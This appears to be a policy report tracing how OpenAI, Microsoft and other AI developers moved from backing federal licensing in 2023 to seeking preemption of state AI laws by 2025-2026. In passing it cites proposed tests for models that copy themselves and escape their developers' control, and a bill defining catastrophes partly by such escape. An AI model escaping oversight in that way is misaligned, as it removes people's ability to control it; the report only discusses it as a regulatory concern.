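# How AI firms' public positions on regulation moved from licensing in 2023 to overriding state laws in 2025

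## Licensing, preemption and the laws at issue

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a government agency to license the most capable AI systems. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing AI systems would be disastrous.

In 2023, executives and legislators were discussing what the federal government should require of AI companies. By 2025, several of the largest companies were asking it to stop states from setting their own requirements. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, safety was a leading concern for many governments in the year after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the Trump administration has actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models. Congress has passed no general law on such models, so the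 binding American rules written specifically for them come from a handful of states. Much of the dispute since 2025 has been over whether those rules should remain in force.

### Licences, approvals and overrides

In this debate, licensing means that a developer needs government permission to build or release certain AI systems, and that the government can revoke that permission. An airline similarly needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration to carry paying passengers in the United States, and the agency can suspend or revoke it.

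Licensing can take the form of prior approval, in which the government clears a particular model before its release. The usual comparison is with medicines, since a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The distinction matters when reading what executives said, because a person can consistently favour licensing companies while opposing clearance of every model.

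Both ideas persisted despite the change of mood after 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic, another large developer, restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then described a possible order that would allow models to reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". President Trump instead signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme. But on 12 June the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described this as a de facto licensing regime that the government had improvised from powers never designed for AI, without due process for the company.

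Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Since 1978, a federal statute has barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In AI policy, a moratorium is a ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not Congress replaces them with federal rules. In 1998, Congress similarly barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, which is one reason opponents of a temporary AI moratorium may doubt that it would stay temporary.

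A federal rule can also set a floor that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is one, and many states set a higher wage. Other federal rules set a ceiling. For example, once the FDA has approved a medical device, a state generally may not add its own safety requirements to the FDA's. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used both terms to criticize a federal bill in June 2026. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, he argued that the bill takes the existing floor on state AI legislation "and turns it into a federal ceiling". He meant that no state could require more than the states' first, modest laws do.

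The industry calls the situation without preemption a "patchwork" of differing state laws, all of which a company selling one product nationwide has to satisfy.

### The six developers

Six companies account for most of the public record on these questions: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. People in the field call them frontier developers because they train the most capable general AI models of the day. Their businesses differ. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor in 2023 and also sold its own AI products, while Google and Meta could fund AI from advertising revenue. Meta also let anyone download its Llama models, which gave it a particular reason to worry about rules that hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models.

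OpenAI and Anthropic both say safety is a main reason they exist. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic explained its reasoning in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, and later that year published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a model's safeguards depend on how dangerous its abilities are.

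xAI is harder to place. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but the company gave its purpose as understanding the universe. The safety document that xAI publishes to comply with California law is, in Bullock's judgement, "barebones". So the safety branding there belongs to the founder more than to the firm. Microsoft, Google and Meta all had large businesses before the present wave of AI and have never rested their identity on its dangers, although the founders of DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014, did talk about them from early on.

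All six companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, a set of voluntary promises to assess and limit severe risks, so having a safety policy does not separate the first group from the rest. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier models and found that the Seoul commitments and a model law proposed by Anthropic had the lightest requirements.

### What the states passed

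California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It has no shutdown clause and does not require an outside audit, though developers must disclose whether they used one.

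New York's RAISE Act is a similar law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The first version also required outside evaluation, but CSIS found that this clause met fierce opposition and was removed before the signing.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in spring 2026, restored the requirement that large developers undergo a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer does what its safety documents or the law require. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that it is the only one of the three state laws to require this. In July 2026 Bullock treated it as enacted but not yet in effect. He thinks the audit clause is well drafted but still expects trouble from it. Auditors are paid by the companies they inspect, so he expects they will tend to compete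 to cause the least inconvenience, and the statute gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write detailed rules that might prevent this.

CSIS found that the most demanding of these bills failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. That makes it harder to judge the companies. A developer that fought SB 1047 and accepted SB 53 may have changed its mind, or legislators may have moved closer to its position.

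### What Washington attempted

The first serious attempt to override the states was a ten-year moratorium inside the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget bill of 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, except laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. One opponent described the defeat to The Markup (2025) as a failure of "backroom deals". The moratorium would have replaced the state laws it suspended with almost no federal rules, so it does not represent the later bills well.

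Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again within months. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was still in talks late in 2025, while the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, conceded that getting a moratorium into the annual defence bill would be difficult, according to Fox News. By then Trump was demanding one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The White House also directly pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

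The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of 4 June 2026, offered defenders of state laws new federal rules in exchange for preemption. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits twice a year. For three years, federal law would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed. He opposed passing it as written because no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating the development", and nobody could be sure how many state laws it would override. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency,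 audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same matters.

The sponsors moved a good way towards that. Over seven weeks of consultation they narrowed the preemption clause, Capitol Releases reported, and on 23 July 2026 they introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the details. The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

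| Developer | Threshold | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Continuing assessment by a verifier that holds a federal licence |

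The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a single incident is catastrophic if it involves 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and the model gave material help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped its developer's control. A provisional suspension would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

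The bill differs greatly from what Altman requested in 2023. Developers would not need permission to train or release a model, and if a suspension went to a hearing, the government would have to justify it. The bill would create licences for auditors rather than developers.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have capped state regulation in a small area. States could not have placed new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and the preemption clause expressly targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, on protecting minors and on their own purchasing. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service.

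### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The new members take their seats in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, like any other bill, lapses if the current Congress has not passed it by then, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

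Commentators agree that the election damaged the Republican plan to override state laws, and Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, said the result ended it. What will replace the plan is less clear. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but saw an opening for a federal standard. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Hashim's highest estimate on the morning after the election was 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives.

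A moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them therefore looks to have no chance of passing in the next two years, but preemption in exchange for federal rules still looks possible. The FRONTIER Act had Democratic sponsors from the start. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that paired an override of state AI laws with a federal power to block unsafe models.

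### Comparing like with like

The same company speaks differently to different audiences. An executive at a Senate hearing answers on the spot to politicians who may be hostile. Policy staff replying to a White House request for comments have weeks to write, and they write for the administration in office. Companies write letters about a particular bill, often to request amendments. Budgets and private lobbying papers show what a company wanted when it was not addressing the public. Comparing an executive's cordial testimony from 2023 with a lobbyist's private memo from 2025 would exaggerate the change in the company's position, and might suggest a change where there was none. It is fairer to compare testimony with testimony and letters with letters.

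The date of a company's statement also matters, because bills change while companies are commenting on them. Legislators added a compulsory outside audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so letters about the bill from May and August may concern different obligations. Support for "preemption" can also mean support for very different policies. Companies that backed the 2025 moratorium wanted the state laws gone with almost nothing to replace them, while backing the FRONTIER Act means accepting audits and emergency suspensions. Supporters of a bill may still object to parts of it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the overall effort behind the Great American AI Act but objected to what its policy director called an "aggressive auditing regime".

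Consistency and support also need to be measured separately. Consistency is whether a company kept its earlier position, and support is whether it favours binding rules. A company that opposed binding rules in 2023 and still opposes them has been consistent. One that asked for licensing, dropped that position and later endorsed a state law with mandatory audits has been inconsistent, but it may now support stricter rules than the first company ever did.

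## What executives told the Senate in 2023 and 2025

The change in the companies' language is easiest to see in Senate testimony. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft testified in 2023. OpenAI's Altman and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, testified again in May 2025, after the change of administration.

The three hearings of 2023 took place before a Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who were working towards a licensing law. The 2025 hearing took place before the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, who opened it by attacking European rules and "needless state overregulation". A witness could have agreed with the senators in both years just to please them, so what Altman and Smith said unprompted, or in reply to open questions, is better evidence of their positions than a "yes" to a leading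 question.

### May 2023: a licence the government could take away

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's public release. In his opening statement, before any senator had asked about licensing, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

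John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's reply is the fullest version of his 2023 position:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could take the licence away, and it would make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
2. The standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy it.
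3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Altman's plan went beyond licensing companies, because a licensed developer would still have had to get each powerful model through tests. That is closer to how the FDA treats a new drug than to an airline's certificate, which does not require the airline to ask permission for each flight. Altman did not say who would decide whether a model had passed, though the agency was the only body in his plan with power to enforce the standards. When Hawley asked whether he would support a six-month pause in development, Altman said no. He argued that audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour from models mattered more, along with standards "that a model needs to pass before training", which would apply earlier than the tests in his plan.

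Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power. People cannot simply decide to build a reactor, he said, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants. Altman agreed that tools like his company's should need a licence and that the agency issuing it should be able to withdraw it. Near the end of the hearing, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, made the same comparison, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

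Altman attached conditions to his support for licensing. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover something as vast as AI, he replied that he wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest way would be to measure the computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that could change as methods improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He proposed lighter rules for smaller companies, open-source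 projects and independent researchers. He told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead.

The manipulation test might have been fairly easy to meet. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Hawley that these models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. Asked what could go wrong with an agency, he said it might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved faster, a danger that dominated his testimony in 2025.

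Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, which is not a frontier developer, testified beside Altman and argued for a different kind of law. Under what she called "precision regulation", Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The law would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For the riskier uses, companies would also have to assess how a system performed on tests for bias and how else it might affect the public, and attest that they had done so. A powerful general model would face few requirements until someone put it to a risky use, which might include screening job applicants.

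Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency, she said she could, but then described only a government with the skills and resources to regulate uses. Hirono pointed out a difficulty with regulating uses. The same tool can write a joke or produce something like election fraud, so it is hard to sort tools by use in advance.

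Altman's request for an agency was not one that every technology executive would have made at that hearing. Graham pushed Montgomery hard towards a licence and an agency, and she would not endorse the agency. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Others at the hearing doubted that an agency would work as Altman described. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted an agency and a safety review like the FDA's, but he warned that a weak agency could give the appearance of action while imposing costs that only big companies could bear. Altman's proposed exemption for small firms partly answered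 that objection, but it would not have stopped a licensed company from influencing its own regulator.

### July 2023: tests before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified at the subcommittee's second hearing, on 25 July 2023. He said the government should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models. He also said new and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. Finally, he asked Congress to fund research on how to measure what AI systems can do, notably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory.

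Amodei focused on testing, whereas Altman had started with an agency that could put a developer out of business by withdrawing its licence. Whether Amodei was asking for licensing depends on who would decide that a model had passed. If the government decided, a developer would need official clearance for each new model, which is prior approval whatever the law calls it. If a private tester decided, the rule would be closer to a compulsory audit. He and Altman held similar views that summer on what should happen to a powerful model before the public can use it. Anthropic had no witness at the May 2025 hearing, so any comparison of its position over time has to use its other statements.

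### September 2023: Microsoft backs a licensing framework

By the third hearing, on 12 September, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a legislative framework. As Blumenthal summarized it in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), companies developing high-risk AI would need a licence, and an independent body with AI expertise would administer the system. The framework also included transparency duties, protections against foreign adversaries, and liability for companies whose products caused harm.

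Smith endorsed the licensing part in his opening statement, where he asked Congress to "require licenses for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios" and to create an independent agency with real oversight. In the version Miller (2023) published the next day in *Transcript*, Smith ended by agreeing with another witness that this was no time for half measures.

Smith (2023) was equally definite in his written evidence, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. He described the proposal as a licensing regime for both models and uses, under an independent body, and said "Microsoft supports this approach". He added that Congress would have to work through many important details.

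Microsoft also wanted licences for computing infrastructure, which the senators' summary did not mention. It had explained this proposal further in a policy blueprint that May. AI systems that control critical services such as the power grid would run only in licensed data centres. To get a licence, an operator would have to build in another way of stopping the system in case the software controls failed. Under a related proposal, developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed cloud providers, which would have to prove that they protected their systems against attack. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, so it would have needed such a licence and was well placed to get one.

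Smith argued for these "safety brakes" by comparing them to safeguards on older machines. Elevators have brakes that catch the car if the cable fails, and governments require airplanes to carry collision avoidance systems and pilots to be able to act on them. During the questions, he compared the proposed licence to a driving licence, because a company would need it before releasing a covered model or application. This requirement for permission before release matters when judging what he said in 2025.

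William Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, was more guarded. He noted that existing laws already cover many uses of AI. He said services in high-risk sectors could face "enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary", while other applications might need less. His position was closer to Montgomery's than to Smith's, since the duties would depend on the sector and the use. He dismissed the fear that the most advanced models might escape human control as science fiction.

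Dally also disagreed with Altman about whether the United States could impose AI standards on other countries. Altman had told Durbin in May that it could, because of the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors. Dally said that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. If he was right, an American licence would bind American companies but not their foreign competitors. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that view, since a government would enforce such standards through its chips.

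### May 2025: "disastrous"

The Commerce Committee called its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Altman and Smith appeared with Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Altman had warned about increasingly powerful models in his 2023 opening statement. In 2025 he left his script to describe learning to program in an attic in St. Louis, and said that America should repeat with AI what it had done with the internet.

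Cruz told him that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and that European standards had killed the technology industry there. He described SB 1047 as a California bill that would have created a sort of motor vehicles department for registering AI models, and said it had been overwhelmingly defeated. In fact, the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

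"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. His explanation strayed somewhat from the question. He said a country cannot make the best models if it falls short on computing infrastructure, algorithms or data. He worried about rules on training data stricter than those elsewhere, and about foreign products winning customers if American companies could not build what people wanted. He was also nervous about setting standards too early.

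Su and Smith agreed with him. Smith added that the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including at the state level, because they would slow innovation.

Cruz had asked Altman about approval by the government, and Altman continued to defend testing, so Lima-Strong went too far in summarizing his answer as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders, Altman called external testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. Smith said that OpenAI and Microsoft decided together, through a joint deployment safety board, whether a model was safe to release. Microsoft then had its own board for the products it built on the model, he said.

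Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cantwell then mentioned HTTP and HTML, the technical conventions that let computers exchange web pages. Such standards have little to do with the safety tests Altman proposed in 2023. He was more revealing about who should act first. He said the industry should work out the standards, and a government body could then adopt them. In 2023 he had wanted an agency to enforce safety standards that a model would have to meet before deployment.

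Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad". He found it difficult to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules and asked for one federal framework with a light touch. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws in a written submission in March 2025.

In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single, light federal approach sounded great. The House passed its ten-year moratorium two weeks later. Altman's answer supports preemption in general but is weak evidence that he wanted that bill.

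In reply to the same question, Smith liked the idea of giving the country time and letting the federal government lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". This seems to conflict with his warning against pre-approval at least an hour earlier. He may have meant a review that advises a company but cannot stop a release, but nobody asked him to clarify.

### The four statements side by side

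| | Altman, May 2023 | Altman, May 2025 | Smith, September 2023 | Smith, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | Developers above a capability threshold | No developer | Developers of advanced models, companies with high-risk uses, and some data centre operators | No developer, though perhaps subject to federal review |
| For what? | Developing and releasing the most capable models | Nothing | Advanced models, high-risk uses, and running AI that controls critical services | Nothing, unless "pre-release reviews" can block a model |
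| From whom? | A new federal agency, with independent auditors checking models | Nobody; one light federal framework would replace differing state rules | An independent oversight body | Nobody at state level; the federal government would lead on product safety |
| Why? | The risks of future, much more powerful systems | Speed, and the American lead over China | Public safety and human control | Faster innovation and wider use of American technology |

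The table leaves out exports, where support for requiring permission continued. All four witnesses in 2025 accepted some limits on selling advanced chips abroad. Smith wanted the chips to go to foreign data centres run by a trusted provider that met security standards, with precautions against uses such as designing a biological weapon. In 2023 he had proposed similar conditions for domestic data centres that ran critical services.

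### How much of the contradiction survives

Altman has a reasonable defence, because the policy he proposed in 2023 differs from the one he condemned in 2025. In 2023 he wanted to license a few companies that were building systems more powerful than any then in existence, with lighter rules for everyone else. In 2025 Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed process on the European model. Right after that exchange, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he knew of nobody on the committee who was proposing European-style pre-approval.

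Altman's 2023 and 2025 positions can be reconciled on ordinary products. When Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman complained that a long process before release kept new models and features from users there for months. His 2023 licensing plan was meant to exempt the models that existed then, so it would not necessarily have caused such delays. He could consistently oppose a rule that delays every product while supporting one for a small number of dangerous models.

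That argument is much weaker when applied to the examples Cruz gave as warnings. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it also spared small firms, and it would not have required the state's approval before release. The European Union's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release either. Altman's own plan, which included a revocable licence and tests before deployment, was stricter in this respect than both measures, though he did not say so.

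Altman had asked for both company licensing and model approval when he told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment, so the distinction between the two does not support the defence either.

The two years between the hearings make Altman's position harder to defend. In 2023 he told Hirono that licensing was justified by what AI would become. In 2025 he told John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that it felt like a new era of human history and that tools were coming whose abilities people could not quite grasp. If the 2023 plan depended on a threshold, he should have used the 2025 hearing to say how close the industry had come to it. He proposed no capability threshold, licence or new agency at that hearing.

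Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but added that regulation could easily go too far and that experience had left him "more afraid" of that. This was the closest he came to saying he had changed his mind. It is also a more convincing explanation than the argument that he had been talking about two different schemes, because the fear was not new. In 2023 he had mentioned losing ground to China as one of the risks of an agency he supported, and by 2025 it had become the main consideration.

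Altman's statements in 2023 and 2025 conflict over whether the government should be able to hold back the most powerful models, but the contradiction is narrower than it appears from the two famous quotations. He volunteered that idea in 2023, then condemned prior approval in 2025 without making an exception for the case he had once thought most important. He wanted some federal rules in both years, and his support for one national framework is consistent with his earlier testimony because the agency he proposed would have been federal. His view of how much federal rules should require did change. His position on independent audits shifted less clearly. In 2023 he would have made them compulsory, and in 2025 he praised outside testing in reply to a question about voluntary evaluations.

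It is harder for Smith to argue that he was talking about the future. In his 2023 written testimony, he conceded that few AI systems yet had enough control over critical services to need safety brakes, but said this was no excuse for delay. The driving licence he used as a comparison is also a form of prior approval, which he warned against in 2025. He can point out that his 2025 wording, "very careful", was milder than "disastrous", and that he left a place for federal reviews before release. If those reviews could stop a model, he still supported a form of prior approval; otherwise, he had given up the central feature of the framework that Microsoft endorsed in 2023.

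### Sincerity and the record

Testimony records who took a position and when, and witnesses before the Judiciary Committee give it under oath, but it is poor evidence of what a company works for in private. Blumenthal knew this from experience, and said at the end of the May 2023 hearing that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", then object to every rule on offer. He thought Altman was different, partly because the two had talked privately. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was physically apparent. Both men may have been right about him, but they could not tell from his sincerity whether OpenAI's lobbyists would support a bill that required licences.

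## Written policy proposals of 2023 and 2025

Within a month of Altman's first Senate testimony, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all put their views on AI regulation in writing. In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published what they wanted from the Trump White House, and Microsoft published part of its case.

Most of the documents are replies to consultations. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, after Trump issued an executive order making American dominance in AI a national policy. Because the two offices asked about different things, the absence of a topic from a reply is only limited evidence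 of a firm's views on it.

### OpenAI in 2023

On 22 May 2023, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay about AI far beyond even artificial general intelligence. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in its member countries. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The founders expected companies to adopt some of the rules voluntarily before individual countries imposed them.

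They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could merge the main efforts into one project, or the developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year. No state law or federal bill discussed so far contains such a limit.

The plan would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. The founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and they compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. Quartz noted that they had not made clear which models would be exempt. The essay does not mention China, although such an international authority could hardly work without Chinese participation.

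OpenAI was more specific three weeks later. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, supported registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. Registration would mean telling the government about a large training run likely to produce such a model, and a licence would be permission to create one.

OpenAI suggested that a developer could need a licence for any model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". The threshold would rise as more capable models were shown to be safe. Competitors could match those models without a licence, and only developers trying to surpass them would need one. This partly addresses the complaint that licensing protects the leading companies, because those companies would bear most of the burden. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a model had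 been "shown to be safe".

To keep the licence, a developer might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt strong security. OpenAI added that licensing suppliers of computing power could help enforce the rules. It compared the scheme to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

OpenAI's comment to the NTIA was weaker than Altman's testimony in two respects. Altman had made independent audits one of the three parts of his plan. The comment said only that outside assessments "may be increasingly valuable" and that it was still unclear how to choose auditors or what they should measure. Altman had also asked for a new agency. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted one, but OpenAI's comment does not say which body would issue the licences. Most of its detailed proposals use the word "could",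 and its one firm commitment is to support developing registration and licensing requirements.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft published the most detailed licensing plan of 2023. In a blueprint of 25 May, Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to run the system. He divided AI technology into layers and proposed different rules for each:

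| Layer | Example | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | A bank's tool for deciding who gets a mortgage | Existing law, applied by agencies and courts with more AI expertise |
| Highly capable models | The most advanced successors to models such as GPT-4 | Safety and security requirements before release, with a licence to develop or deploy |
| Data centres | The Iowa site where OpenAI developed GPT-4 | A licence for the operator, based on security and safety |

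Smith did not want a general licence for applications. He pointed out that a bank may not discriminate by race when it lends money, and that using AI gives it no new defence. He made an exception for systems that control critical services, which he proposed should run only in licensed data centres. By September he had gone further and backed Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, which covered high-risk uses as well as models.

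The regulator would first have to decide which models needed a licence. Smith thought the amount of computing power used in training was the best available measure, but he expected it to become outdated as developers learned to train capable models with less. He wanted to start with this measure and soon replace it with a test of what models could do.

A developer seeking a licence might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. The process would include several checkpoints, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Smith praised the American companies' safety standards but argued that society should not leave these matters to developers' "good judgment and self-restraint".

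The data centre licence was partly a way to enforce the model licence. Training a highly capable model takes so much computing power that a data centre operator would almost certainly notice it. Smith suggested that operators check who their customers are, as banks must, and report very large computing jobs to the regulator. The regulator could then find out whether the customer had the necessary licence. Operators might also have to help enforce export controls.

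GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out that such rules could protect established companies from competition. Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, which a start-up would struggle to match. Smith had partly anticipated this objection, saying that the operator of a licensed data centre need not be a large cloud company and that developers should have several licensed suppliers to choose from. That would help a small company rent computing power, but the company would still bear the cost of qualifying for a model licence.

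The legal half of the blueprint mentions neither China nor preemption. Smith noted that models can cross borders, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can easily send them abroad. He concluded that licensing needed international cooperation. In 2025, companies more often cited foreign competition as a reason to reduce domestic regulation.

Microsoft repeated the licensing proposal in its comment to the NTIA. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability* listed licensing among Microsoft's six recommendations and described it as covering foundation models and infrastructure providers.

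### Google's hub and spokes

Google wanted existing regulators to handle most AI oversight. In its NTIA comment, as quoted by Competition Policy International, the company supported "a hub-and-spoke approach" in place of a "Department of AI". NIST, the hub, would provide technical guidance to the regulators of particular industries, the spokes. A banking regulator would deal with AI in lending, for example, and a medical regulator with AI in diagnosis. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued that AI would affect so many industries that the country needed regulators who understood each one.

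Google wanted industry regulators to enforce the rules, so the Washington Examiner's objection that NIST has no enforcement power is less of a problem than it sounds. Google's approach would leave a gap for general-purpose models. If a chatbot could help someone design a dangerous virus, its developer might release it to the public without selling it to a hospital or a bank, and no industry regulator would clearly be responsible for checking it first. OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licensing for this kind of model.

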